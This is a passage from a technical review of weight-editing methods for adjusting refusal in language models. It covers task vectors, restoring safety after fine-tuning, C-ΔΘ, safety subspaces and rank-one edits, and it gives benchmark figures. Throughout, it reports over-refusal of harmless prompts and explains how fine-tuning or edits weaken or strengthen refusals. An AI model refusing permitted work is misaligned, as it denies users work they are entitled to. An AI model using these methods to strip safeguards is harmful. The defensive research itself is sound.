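Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) described three operations on task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Adding two vectors to a model should give it both skills, and subtracting one should remove the corresponding skill. Combining vectors from related tasks by analogy can produce a vector for a task that has little training data.

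θ′ = θ + α(τ₁ + τ₂)

θ′ = θ − ατ

τ(D) ≈ τ(C) + τ(B) − τ(A)

In the analogy, A is to B as C is to D. The researchers wanted a model to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews (D) without labelled Yelp examples. They took the task vector for judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews (C), added the one for predicting the text of Yelp reviews (B), and subtracted the one for predicting the text of Amazon reviews (A). A small language model's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after direct training on labelled Yelp reviews.

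Addition worked well for an image-recognition model. With the vectors for two tasks added, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite photos, the model was on average 98.9% as accurate as separate specialised models. With all eight task vectors added, it was 91.2% as accurate.

Negation was the more important operation for safety. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original model on polite comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. Adding a random vector of the same size changed neither measure.

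A standard approximation explains why reversing the sign can reverse the effect. Let B(θ) measure how readily a model shows some behaviour, and let g be the gradient, which lists how much B changes with each weight. For small edits,

B(θ + ατ) ≈ B(θ) + α(g · τ)

Fine-tuning on toxic text produces a task vector τ for which g · τ is positive, so adding ατ to the weights with a negative α makes toxic output less likely. The same edit changes any other behaviour, with gradient h, by about α(h · τ). To leave the behaviours the engineer wants to keep mostly unchanged, τ must therefore be nearly perpendicular to their gradients.

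The image tasks roughly met this condition. Their task vectors were close to perpendicular, except when the tasks were similar, such as reading handwritten digits and reading photographed digits. Refusing hate and refusing violence are presumably more alike than reading digits and classifying satellite photos, so edits for different harm categories should interfere with each other more.

### Subtracting a harm vector

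In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) applied negation to chat models. They fine-tuned a copy on harmful answers, computed its task vector and subtracted that from the model they wanted to make safer. Because changing every weight risks damaging other abilities, they also tried keeping only the vector's largest entries and setting the rest to zero. They then steered the edited model's activations towards safe answers.

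These are the attack success rates on AdvBench:

| | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Mathematics model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 19.8% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 92.2% |
| Full harm vector subtracted | 21.7% | 63.1% | 50.8% | 59.8% |
| Trimmed harm vector subtracted | 12.9% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 62.1% |
| Steering only | 14.6% | 44.2% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Trimmed subtraction and steering | 6.2% | 24.2% | 37.7% | 51.5% |

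Subtracting the full vector helped the specialised models but made the two general chat models slightly worse. Trimming the vector fixed this, perhaps because its many small entries are mostly unrelated to harm and together do more damage than good. However, Hazra and colleagues didn't search for the best settings, so the full vector might also have worked with a smaller α.

The combined method lowered over-refusal on XSTest from 17.8% to 8.7% in Llama-2 and raised it slightly in Mistral, from 5.2% to 5.7%. Adding a refusal direction usually increases refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, so subtracting a tendency to give harmful answers may not be the same as adding a tendency to refuse. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46.9% to 45.6% in Llama-2 and from 62.0% to 60.1% in Mistral, and fell further as the researchers kept more of the harm vector.

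### Adding safety back after fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its own data often weakens the model's refusals, even when the data contains nothing harmful. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, treated this loss as something arithmetic can reverse. They suppose that fine-tuning adds a useful task vector τ and accidentally removes some amount λ of a safety vector s:

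θ(fine-tuned) = θ(aligned) + τ − λs

Adding γs to these weights leaves a loss of (λ − γ)s, which is zero when γ equals λ. If γ is larger than λ, the model ends up more cautious than it was before fine-tuning. Nobody knows λ in advance, so the researchers used γ = 0.5 throughout.

Bhardwaj and colleagues obtained s by comparing the chat model with a copy whose safety training they had deliberately weakened. Subtracting the pretrained model's weights from those of the finished chat model would have captured helpfulness as well as safety, because the training between these stages teaches both.

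They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on instructions in three languages, on code and on mathematics. After lightweight fine-tuning, which trains a few added weights, an average of 18.6% of answers on three existing safety tests were unsafe. Adding the safety vector and randomly dropping 30% of the fine-tuning changes while enlarging the rest reduced this to 5.1%. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the same two steps reduced unsafe answers from 9.2% to 1.5%. They also lowered performance on the new tasks by an average of 2.41% after lightweight fine-tuning and 0.47% after full fine-tuning.

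The safety vector also reduced unsafe answers outside the data used to compute it. They fell from 18.2% to 5.4% on HarmfulQA, which covers different topics, and from 53.6% to 27.4% on Vietnamese translations. This breadth is useful for restoring a model's general safety, but the game studio needs to raise refusal of hateful requests alone, and a vector that works across topics is unlikely to do that. The tests also didn't measure over-refusal.

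Several later methods refine the same idea. *LSSF* (2026) adds back only the low-rank part of the safety vector, the few directions that account for most of the change. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its method led to fewer harmful answers on AdvBench than the other repairs it compared, in three model families. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes a refusal direction into the weights, so it needs no extra fine-tuned copy. *HyperSafe* (2026) rejects this approach because changing deployed weights may damage what the model learned in fine-tuning, and attaches a separate safety network instead.

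These methods are hard to compare because researchers damage and repair different models in each study. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) therefore used one procedure in *SafeTune* for 16 combinations of model and harmless training data. Refusal of harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks, fell in 15 of the 16 combinations, by as much as 64.5 points. They then compared task arithmetic with two slower repairs. One repeats the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects safety, and the other trains the fine-tuned model against harmful answers.

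| Fine-tuned model | Before repair | Task arithmetic | Constrained retraining | Training against harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic takes seconds and had the best score when the loss was mild, but it fell well behind after larger losses. In the mild case it overshot, as the formula predicts. The repaired model refuses considerably more of these requests than Llama-3.1-8B did before fine-tuning (80.3%). The comparison leaves out over-refusal, which may also have risen.

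A general repair can also fail to restore refusals in the category that matters to the operator. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on loan decisions, it still refused 87.5% of ordinary harmful requests, down from 91.5%, but it refused no requests for discriminatory lending, down from 8.3%. The recovery step raised the refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests to 93.5%, above its original level, but raised the rate for discriminatory lending only to 4.2%. The lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so that test probably had only 24 prompts.

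### Finding the weights that matter for refusal

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tried to build a separate weight edit for each harm category. Their method, C-ΔΘ, differs from a classical task vector in two ways. It uses a mask to limit which weights can change, and it computes the edit as the difference between two fine-tuned copies of the model, one trained to refuse and one trained to comply.

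The mask selects channels in the feed-forward parts of the model. A channel is one of the numbers that a feed-forward part adds to the residual stream, together with the weights that produce it. Llama-3.1-8B has 126,976 eligible channels, or 4,096 in each of 31 layers.

The researchers run the model twice on the same harmful prompt, followed once by the opening of a refusal, such as "I must politely decline", and once by the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure! Allow me to". They score each channel by how much the next-token prediction in the refusing run would change if that channel took its value from the complying run. Swapping each channel in turn would be slow, so they estimate the effect from gradients at a few points between the two runs.

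They average the size of the effect over many prompts and keep the top 15% or 20% of channels. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20% comes to 25,395 channels, which contain less than 5% of the model's weights. Most of these channels are in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with few in between.

The editing stage uses 700 harmful prompts from one category, taken from the data that Lee and colleagues made for CAST. One copy of the model learns to begin its answers to these prompts with a refusal, and the other learns to begin with agreement. During training, the software sets the gradient of every weight outside the mask to zero, so those weights stay as they were. If θ⁺ is the refusing copy and θ⁻ the complying one, the edited model is

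θ′ = θ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

The original weights cancel in the brackets, so the edit is one task vector minus another. Anything both copies learn also cancels. Suppose training changes two weights by (3, 2) in the refusing copy and by (−1, 2) in the complying copy. The difference is (4, 0), so the edit leaves the second weight at its original value. The engineer then tries different values of α without further training.

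### Comparison with steering, CAST and unmasked edits

Kasliwal and colleagues tested C-ΔΘ in 30 settings, pairing each of six Llama and Gemma models with each of five categories. They compared it with constant steering, CAST's gated steering, and an unmasked edit that also subtracts a complying copy from a refusing one but can change all the feed-forward output weights. Each cell of the table for Llama-3.1-8B gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused.

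| Category | Unmodified | C-ΔΘ | Unmasked edit | CAST | Constant steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1.2% / 42.2% | 2.6% / 83.6% | 15.4% / 86.0% | 1.8% / 81.8% | 25.0% / 84.6% |
| Hate | 1.4% / 61.8% | 1.0% / 83.6% | 0.8% / 79.6% | 2.6% / 79.2% | 25.0% / 82.8% |
| Health advice | 1.2% / 12.2% | 10.8% / 51.4% | 13.8% / 49.2% | 1.8% / 45.2% | 25.0% / 51.8% |
| Legal advice | 1.2% / 4.4% | 6.2% / 42.6% | 7.6% / 46.8% | 2.6% / 38.2% | 25.0% / 48.4% |
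| Sexual content | 1.2% / 8.4% | 7.2% / 63.8% | 3.8% / 63.6% | 2.0% / 49.2% | 25.0% / 52.2% |

Constant steering comes out worst. It uses one general refusal vector for all five categories, so its over-refusal is 25.0% in each row, and in other models it reached 68.0%. C-ΔΘ refused 0.6% to 15.8% of harmless prompts across the 30 settings. (The paper's summary gives 12.8% as the maximum, which overlooks the legal edit in Gemma-2-9B.)

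The mask reduced over-refusal in only a little more than half of the 30 settings. The crime row is the strongest evidence for it. At similar rates of harmful refusal, C-ΔΘ refused 2.6% of harmless prompts and the unmasked edit refused 15.4%. Few other settings show such a large gap. For sexual content in the same model, the unmasked edit refused about half as many harmless prompts as C-ΔΘ and the same number of harmful ones.

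CAST compares better with C-ΔΘ than the paper's conclusion suggests. It nearly matched C-ΔΘ on crime in Llama-3.1-8B and was clearly better on legal advice in Gemma-3-12B, where it refused 47.4% of the category's prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones, compared with 36.2% and 11.8% for C-ΔΘ. But CAST's gate was unreliable. On crime in Llama-3.2-1B, CAST's results were identical to those of constant steering (48.6% over-refusal), so the gate apparently fired on every prompt. On sexual content in Llama-3.2-3B, the gate hardly ever fired, and refusal reached only 9.8%. C-ΔΘ has no gate that can fail, and it adds no computation to each request.

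As in the original tests of CAST, the harmless prompts were everyday instructions. The studio's fight scenes would be a much harder test.

### How much the mask contributes

Kasliwal and colleagues credit the mask for C-ΔΘ's precision. To test this, they repeated the edits on the lowest-scoring channels, keeping everything else the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal of harmful requests was on average about 20 points lower than with the original mask. In Gemma-3-4B, the average difference was less than 4 points. Editing Gemma's lowest-scoring channels still raised refusal of crime-related requests from 34.8% to 79.8%, compared with 90.8% for the highest-scoring channels. The choice of channels therefore appears to matter much more in some models than in others.

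The researchers also tried an edit that could change weights in every layer, including the attention parts. The figures for Gemma-3-4B again give harmless refusals before harmful ones:

| Category | Full edit, α = 1.0 | Full edit, α = 1.5 | C-ΔΘ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 2.2% / 83.6% | 7.8% / 96.0% | 2.8% / 90.8% |
| Hate | 1.0% / 86.4% | 1.4% / 92.4% | 1.2% / 91.0% |
| Health advice | 4.2% / 47.2% | 40.2% / 89.0% | 9.6% / 52.2% |
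| Legal advice | 3.2% / 23.8% | 34.4% / 81.8% | 11.2% / 36.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.6% / 83.0% | 32.2% / 99.0% | 3.2% / 74.2% |

The paper's main comparison uses α = 1.5, where the full edit causes heavy over-refusal. At α = 1.0, the full edit is about as good as C-ΔΘ overall and better on sexual content. Its main drawback is that over-refusal rises steeply between these two strengths, which makes α hard to set safely. In this model, the mask seems to help more by making the edit easier to tune than by improving the best result.

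The complying copy may matter more. The researchers also fine-tuned models on refusals alone and used them directly. Those models refused nearly all harmful prompts, but also between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless ones. A model fine-tuned only on refusals can fit its training data by refusing everything. But the refusal-only models also lacked a mask and an adjustable α, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the complying copy.

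### Abilities, weak categories and repeatability

C-ΔΘ mostly preserved knowledge and mathematical ability. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most 2.5 points. The largest loss was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those about length and format. The edit for sexual content lowered Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score from 73.9% to 65.4%, and the health and legal edits each lowered it by 5 points. Gemma-3-4B's score fell by at most one point. An operator whose software relies on exact formatting would notice the larger losses.

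Health and legal advice gave the weakest results. With C-ΔΘ, Llama-3.1-8B refused 51.4% of the health prompts and Gemma-3-12B refused only 14.2%. Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that models don't distinguish these requests from harmless ones as clearly as they do requests about crime or hate. The test prompts may also be part of the reason. One "health" example asks for three words on feeling unwell, which few policies would forbid, so a model that answers it isn't obviously failing.

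Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The paper also lists two strengths (α = 3.0 and α = 0.7) for the same crime edit in Llama-3.1-8B, so anyone reproducing it would have to search for α again.

### Effects on other categories

The tests so far compare one harm category with everyday instructions, so they measure selectivity. To see what each edit does to other kinds of harm, Kasliwal and colleagues ran every edited model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. These are the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

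| Requests | Unmodified | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual-content edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Hate | 76.2% | 95.0% | 86.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Health advice | 50.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Legal advice | 65.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sexual content | 67.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

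Every edit raised refusal in every row, so the edits were not specific to their categories. The crime edit raised refusal of health advice from 50% to 90% and of legal advice from 65% to 100%, while refusal of crime itself rose by only 10 points because it was already high. The health row is based on about ten prompts and the legal row on a few dozen at most, but the pattern is the same in the larger groups.

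The hate edit, the one the studio would want, raised refusal of hate less than any of the other edits did. This may be partly because it was a weaker edit overall. It also raised refusal of sexual content by 25 points, more than twice its effect on hate. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, the legal edit left refusal of the core legal prompts at 10% but raised refusal of crime from 40.6% to 72.8%.

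Kasliwal and colleagues present this transfer as a benefit, and it is one for an operator who wants a model to be more cautious about everything. But it also means that the edits mostly adjust refusal in general, which is a drawback for an operator who wants different rules for different categories.

The masks overlap in a way that fits this result. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of channels two masks share by the number that appear in either. The average over all pairs of categories was 0.571. For masks of equal size, an index J means that each shares a fraction

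2J / (1 + J) = 1.142 / 1.571 = 0.73

of its channels with the other. Two random masks of this size would share only 20%.

The design of C-ΔΘ probably makes this overlap larger. The scoring stage compares a refusing opening with a complying one on the same prompt, and the same openings are used for all five categories. It should therefore find channels that distinguish refusing from complying regardless of subject. The editing stage then trains both copies on the same hateful prompts, so much of what they learn about hate as a subject cancels in the subtraction. Neither stage penalises refusal of other categories.

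Subtracting one edit from another doesn't look promising as a cure. Suppose the effects of edits simply add up, and an engineer wants the hate edit without its 25-point effect on sexual content. The crime edit raises refusal of sexual content by 30 points, so subtracting 25/30, or 0.83, of it would cancel the spillover. But the crime edit also raises refusal of hate by 18.8 points, so the combined effect on hate would be

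10.0 − 0.83 × 18.8 = −5.6

and the model would refuse less hate than before. Refusal rates near 100% don't really add up this way, so the number is only a rough guide, but it shows how little of the hate edit is particular to hate.

A more direct remedy would be to train both copies on requests for fight scenes, paired with answers that comply. Neither copy would then learn to refuse violence, so applying the difference between their weights should leave the model's handling of violence roughly unchanged. Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmful prompts from the target category, so their results don't show how well this would work.

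### Merging two edits

An operator with rules for several categories would want to combine several edits in one model. Kasliwal and colleagues merge two edits channel by channel. Where both masks include a channel, they average the two changes, and where only one does, they halve its change. Both rules amount to taking half of each edit everywhere:

θ′ = θ + ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two edits, already multiplied by their own strengths. These are the refusal rates for the harmful prompts in each category:

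| Model and merged edits | Category | With its own edit | With the merged edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual content and health | Sexual content | 88.2% | 82.2% |
| | Health advice | 53.0% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sexual content and health | Sexual content | 51.8% | 32.6% |
| | Health advice | 35.8% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, crime and hate | Crime | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| | Hate | 88.2% | 82.0% |

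The merged sexual-and-health edit lost 6 and 13 points in Gemma, and 19 and 7 points in Llama. The merged crime-and-hate edit lost much less. In Gemma, over-refusal also fell, from about 6% with either edit alone to 1.6%, and the researchers conclude that merging makes refusal more selective. A simpler explanation is that merging halves each edit's strength, and weaker edits cause less over-refusal. Testing each edit alone at half strength would distinguish between the two explanations.

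The merged edits kept between 62% and 99% of each category's gain over the unmodified model, even though merging halved each edit's strength. If each edit affected only its own category, and in proportion to its strength, only half the gain would have remained. Some of the original edits may have been stronger than necessary. The cross-category table suggests another reason, that each edit also improves the other's category and so makes up part of what the other lost.

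### Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

Adding or subtracting safety without affecting general abilities would be easier if safety occupied its own region of the weights. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ranked by size, to find the main directions of the weight changes from safety training. All combinations of these directions form the candidate safety subspace.

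They then fine-tuned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. The subspace captured the same share of both changes, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have captured more of the change from harmful training. Changes within the subspace had a stronger effect than changes along random directions, but they increased both mathematical ability and harmfulness.

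In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then tried to remove the harmfulness. In the smallest Qwen model, fine-tuning raised accuracy on mathematics from 47% to 60% and the average harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale of 1 to 5. Removing the part of the weight change in the candidate subspace lowered both. Accuracy fell faster than it did when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

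Perhaps the researchers had just chosen the wrong subspace. To check, they compared the main directions of different weight changes with one another, using the measure

overlap = (sum of squared cosines between the two sets) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

which is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 when one set lies wholly within the other. Safety training and harmful training push refusal in opposite directions, so they should share a safety subspace if one exists. But the changes from general alignment training and from harmful training were never the most similar pair. The largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics. A similar comparison of activations found that harmful prompts often overlapped with mathematics problems as much as with other harmful prompts.

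Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, and that filtering out harmful directions will also remove a comparable amount of ability. This is a problem for methods such as *LSSF*, which assume that a few directions account for most of a model's safety. Seth and colleagues also call that assumption contested.

The finding is only limited evidence against task vectors, because the experiments compare whole sets of large directions and can miss a small one. If two weight changes shared 99 main directions and each had one of its own, their overlap would be at least 0.99, yet the unshared direction might be the one that controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations has a powerful effect on refusal, and an average over many directions would hide that kind of structure. Adding a task vector also doesn't require a region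 reserved for safety, only a change that raises refusal and has little effect on other abilities. The crime edit in Llama-3.1-8B is an example of such a change. It nearly doubled refusal of crime-related requests and lowered the model's mathematics score by 1.2 points.

None of these experiments compares one type of harm with another, but they make it seem less likely that an engineer could find a subspace for hate just by looking at the largest changes from training on hateful prompts. If that approach can't separate harmful answers from mathematics, it is even less likely to separate hate from violence, which models refuse for much the same reasons.

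## Weight edits computed from activations, without fine-tuning

Most of the edits in the previous section required at least one extra fine-tuned copy of the model. Several recent methods instead measure activations, as steering does, and use matrix arithmetic to compute a weight change from the measurements. The result is an ordinary model file, which the game studio could run on standard software with no loss of speed.

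### Writing a vector into a weight matrix

In each layer, two matrices write to the residual stream: the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the feed-forward part. Let W be one of them and h the vector it receives, so that it writes Wh. Let s be a steering vector of length 1. The edit adds αsqᵀ to W, a matrix in which every column is a multiple of s. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. The edited matrix writes

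(W + αsqᵀ)h = Wh + α(q · h)s

The edit therefore moves the output only along s, as steering does. But steering adds the same amount every time, while here the amount depends on q · h, which measures how well the input matches a pattern q. (A constant push would need a bias term, a fixed vector added to the output, and many current models have none in these matrices.)

Suppose q = (1, 0.5). The input (2, 0) gives a push of 2α along s, and (0, 2) gives a push of α. But (−1, 0) gives −α, so if s is a refusal direction, the edit makes refusal less likely for that input. The effect of the edit therefore depends on q as well as s.

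Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, wrote a refusal direction into every matrix that feeds the residual stream, using the average of W's rows as q. This makes q · h the average of the numbers in Wh, which has no obvious connection to harm and isn't guaranteed to be positive. If this average stays roughly the same across requests, the edit acts much like constant steering.

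Even so, the edit raised refusal of harmful requests in all nine models that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested. Yi-6B's refusal rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while its compliance with everyday instructions fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. Compliance fell most in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%. Everyday instructions are again a lenient test of over-refusal. The harmful requests came from 11 categories, but the researchers report only the overall refusal rate.

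### Training-free task vectors

Perin and colleagues choose q so that the push has the right sign on average. Their method, training-free task vectors, dates from September 2026. It starts from a difference-of-means steering vector s for a trait. The researchers also record μ, the average input to W on the examples that produced s. Singular value decomposition then breaks W into input directions u₁, u₂, … and strengths σ₁, σ₂, …, where W stretches an input along uᵢ by a factor of σᵢ. The pattern is

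q = ±σ₁u₁ ± σ₂u₂ ± …

and each sign matches the sign of μ · uᵢ.

For example, suppose W has strengths 3 and 1 along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average input is μ = (2, −1). Then q = (3, −1), and q · μ = 6 + 1 = 7. With the signs chosen this way, no term in q · μ can be negative, so the edit never pushes the average input away from the trait. It can still push individual inputs away, such as (−1, 1), for which q · (−1, 1) = −4.

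The length of q always equals the size of W, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared weights (√10 here). Setting α = 0.04 therefore changes any matrix by 4% of its size, so α is easier to interpret than the strength of an ordinary steering vector. The experiments used α between 0.03 and 0.05.

The pattern q also doesn't depend on s. If two edits use the same μ, adding them gives the edit for the sum of their steering vectors:

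s₁qᵀ + s₂qᵀ = (s₁ + s₂)qᵀ

In practice, Perin and colleagues estimate μ from each trait's own examples, so q differs between traits and the rule holds only approximately.

This property has a drawback for harm categories. A hate edit and a crime edit with the same q would be exactly as similar as their steering vectors, and Joad and colleagues found a cosine of 0.92 between those two vectors in Gemma. To separate the edits, an engineer would have to give each a different q. Suppose hateful requests produce the average input (2, 1) and fight scenes produce (1, 2). Then q = (0.67, −0.33) gives a push of 1 for hateful requests and 0 for fight scenes, like a gate built into the weights. Perin and colleagues didn't design their q for this purpose.

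The researchers tested edits for evil (malicious answers), hallucination (invented facts) and sycophancy (flattering agreement). These traits are not harm categories, and the tests did not measure refusal. A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100. For each method, the researchers kept the setting with the highest trait score among those whose answers scored at least 70 out of 100 for coherence. The last two columns show methods that require fine-tuning.

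| Llama-3.1-8B | Unmodified | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free vector | Classical task vector | Difference of two fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| Hallucination | 17.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 94.5 | 99.1 |
| Sycophancy | 3.6 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 94.6 | 89.6 | 87.1 |
| MMLU, lowest of the three edits | 68.3% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 68.1% | 65.2% | 63.3% |
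| GSM8K, lowest of the three edits | 77.1% | 73.1% | 73.8% | 73.4% | 60.0% | 36.1% |

Among the methods that need no fine-tuning, the training-free vector had the strongest effect on all three traits and barely changed MMLU scores, but the evil edit only just met the coherence limit, with a score of 70.6. Reversing the sign of α suppressed the traits when prompts asked for them. This reduced the evil score from 95.4 to 0.5, while steering reduced it to 58.7 and Steer2Edit to 0.1.

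Perin and colleagues also compared their weight edit with activation steering at the same layer and over the same range of strengths. The edit still produced more of the trait for a given loss on MMLU, which they attribute to storing the change in the weights. The reason may be that the edit's effect on activations varies with the input, but they didn't test this.

### Choosing which components to edit

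*Steer2Edit* makes a separate rank-one edit to each attention head and feed-forward neuron that it selects. (The attention part of a layer contains several heads that work side by side.) For each of these components, q is Wᵀs rescaled to length 1, which makes the push proportional to

s · Wh

This is how far the component's own output already extends along s, so the edit amplifies or weakens an existing contribution.

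To decide which components to edit, the method takes each one's average output and computes its cosine with s, written g. Components with g near zero stay as they were. The others get an edit with the same sign as g and the size

(|g| − ρa) / (ρ(1 − a))

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and a sets how selective it is. With ρ = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the cutoff is 0.16. A head with g = 0.20 gets an edit of 1, one with g = −0.18 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.10 gets none.

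Editing components separately can improve selectivity, which adding the same amount to the projection for every request can't do. Suppose head A adds 2 to the projection on the refusal direction for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one that sounds dangerous, while head B adds 1 for both. The totals are 3 and 1. Doubling head A's output raises the harmful request's total to 5 and leaves the harmless one's at 1. However, g only measures how closely a head's average output aligns with the refusal direction, so the method could also amplify a head like B, which doesn't distinguish between the two requests.

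The researchers tested Llama-2-7B on disguised harmful requests and on OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts:

| Llama-2-7B | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Steering, moderate strength | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Steering, highest strength | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% |

The edited model refused 28 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the moderately steered model did, with about the same over-refusal. But its average accuracy on three tests of mathematics, programming and common sense fell from 35.5% to 28.0%, and the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model that also accepts images, the edit barely changed accuracy (76.6% to 76.0%) but raised refusal of disguised requests from 73.9% to 98.2%.

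The safety edits fell mostly on a few attention heads in late layers. Spreading the changes over all components left Llama-2-7B with a refusal rate of 0.05%, so the choice of components matters. *C-ΔΘ* raised refusal by editing only feed-forward channels, so attention heads can't be the only place to adjust it.

SPECTRA, the method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, also amplifies a matrix's existing output along the refusal direction. It finds the directions in which the matrix's output is strongest on harmful prompts, then amplifies only the part of the output in those directions. The researchers describe the edit as self-gating because harmless requests should produce little output there. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since harmless text may also produce strong output in some of those directions.

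A preliminary test without this filter used a Llama-2-7B model after medical fine-tuning. Writing the original chat model's refusal direction into the weights reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, while using the fine-tuned model's own direction reduced it only to 25%. An operator repairing a fine-tuned model should therefore try the original direction first.

### Tying the answer to the model's judgement of safety

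Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, tried to make whether a model answers a request depend on whether it represents the request as safe. At each layer, they train two linear classifiers on the layer's output. One separates benign requests from toxic ones and gives a benign direction b. The other separates answered requests from refused ones and gives an answer direction a. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in all 12 models they examined, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

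The edited matrix W′ has to satisfy

a · W′h = c(b · Wh)

for every input h, where c adjusts for the different spreads of the two projections. The smallest change that achieves this is again rank-one:

W′ = W + a(cWᵀb − Wᵀa)ᵀ

The edit replaces the matrix's original output along the answer direction a with c times the projection on the safety direction b. Suppose c = 0.5. A harmless request that the model wrongly refuses has a projection of 2 on b and −1 on a. After the edit, its projection on a is 1, which favours answering. A harmful request that the model wrongly answers has projections of −2 on b and 1 on a, and the edit changes the latter to −1, which favours refusal. Constant steering couldn't correct both errors, because it shifts the projection on a by the same amount for every request.

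Editing one layer changes what later layers receive, so the researchers recompute the directions and repeat the edit up to 30 times. They keep the version that does best on a separate set of prompts.

They tested the method on difficult prompts, selected because the original models had handled them wrongly. On average, harmful compliance fell by 18.5 points and over-refusal by 22 points, and the models kept about 96% of their scores on six ability tests. The edit mainly reduced whichever error was more common at the start. This was harmful compliance in Mistral-7B, which had complied with 81% of the harmful prompts, and over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, which had complied with only 7% but refused 53% of the harmless prompts.

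The improvement carried over poorly to OR-Bench, which the researchers had not used to compute the edits. Both error rates fell in only two of the 12 models. In the other ten, one fell and the other rose, as in these examples:

| Model | Toxic prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (4B) | 2.1% → 7.6% | 58.8% → 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% → 5.8% | 48.2% → 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.7% → 17.3% | 7.3% → 37.3% |
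| Qwen3-14B | 4.4% → 3.1% | 40.3% → 51.9% |

Phi-4 gained more than it lost, but LLM-VA was supposed to remove this trade-off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks define harm differently, so a benign direction learned from one benchmark probably reflects that benchmark's definition.

LLM-VA may also be a poor fit for the game studio, because the edited model would be less likely to write the threat scene if it classifies the scene as unsafe. An engineer could instead train the first classifier to separate what the studio forbids from what it allows, but the published method only separates benign requests from toxic ones.

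### Rescaling the weights behind an unwanted instruction

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (October 2026), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues look for weights that have more influence when an instruction asks for an unwanted behaviour. Their method doesn't use a steering vector. To reduce sexist answers, they wrote 25 questions about gender and paired each with two instructions, one to answer in a sexist way and one to answer fairly.

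For each number that a matrix receives, they measure its average activity under the sexist orders, n(sexist), and under the fair ones, n(fair). They rank the weights that multiply this number by

|weight| × (n(sexist) − n(fair)/r)

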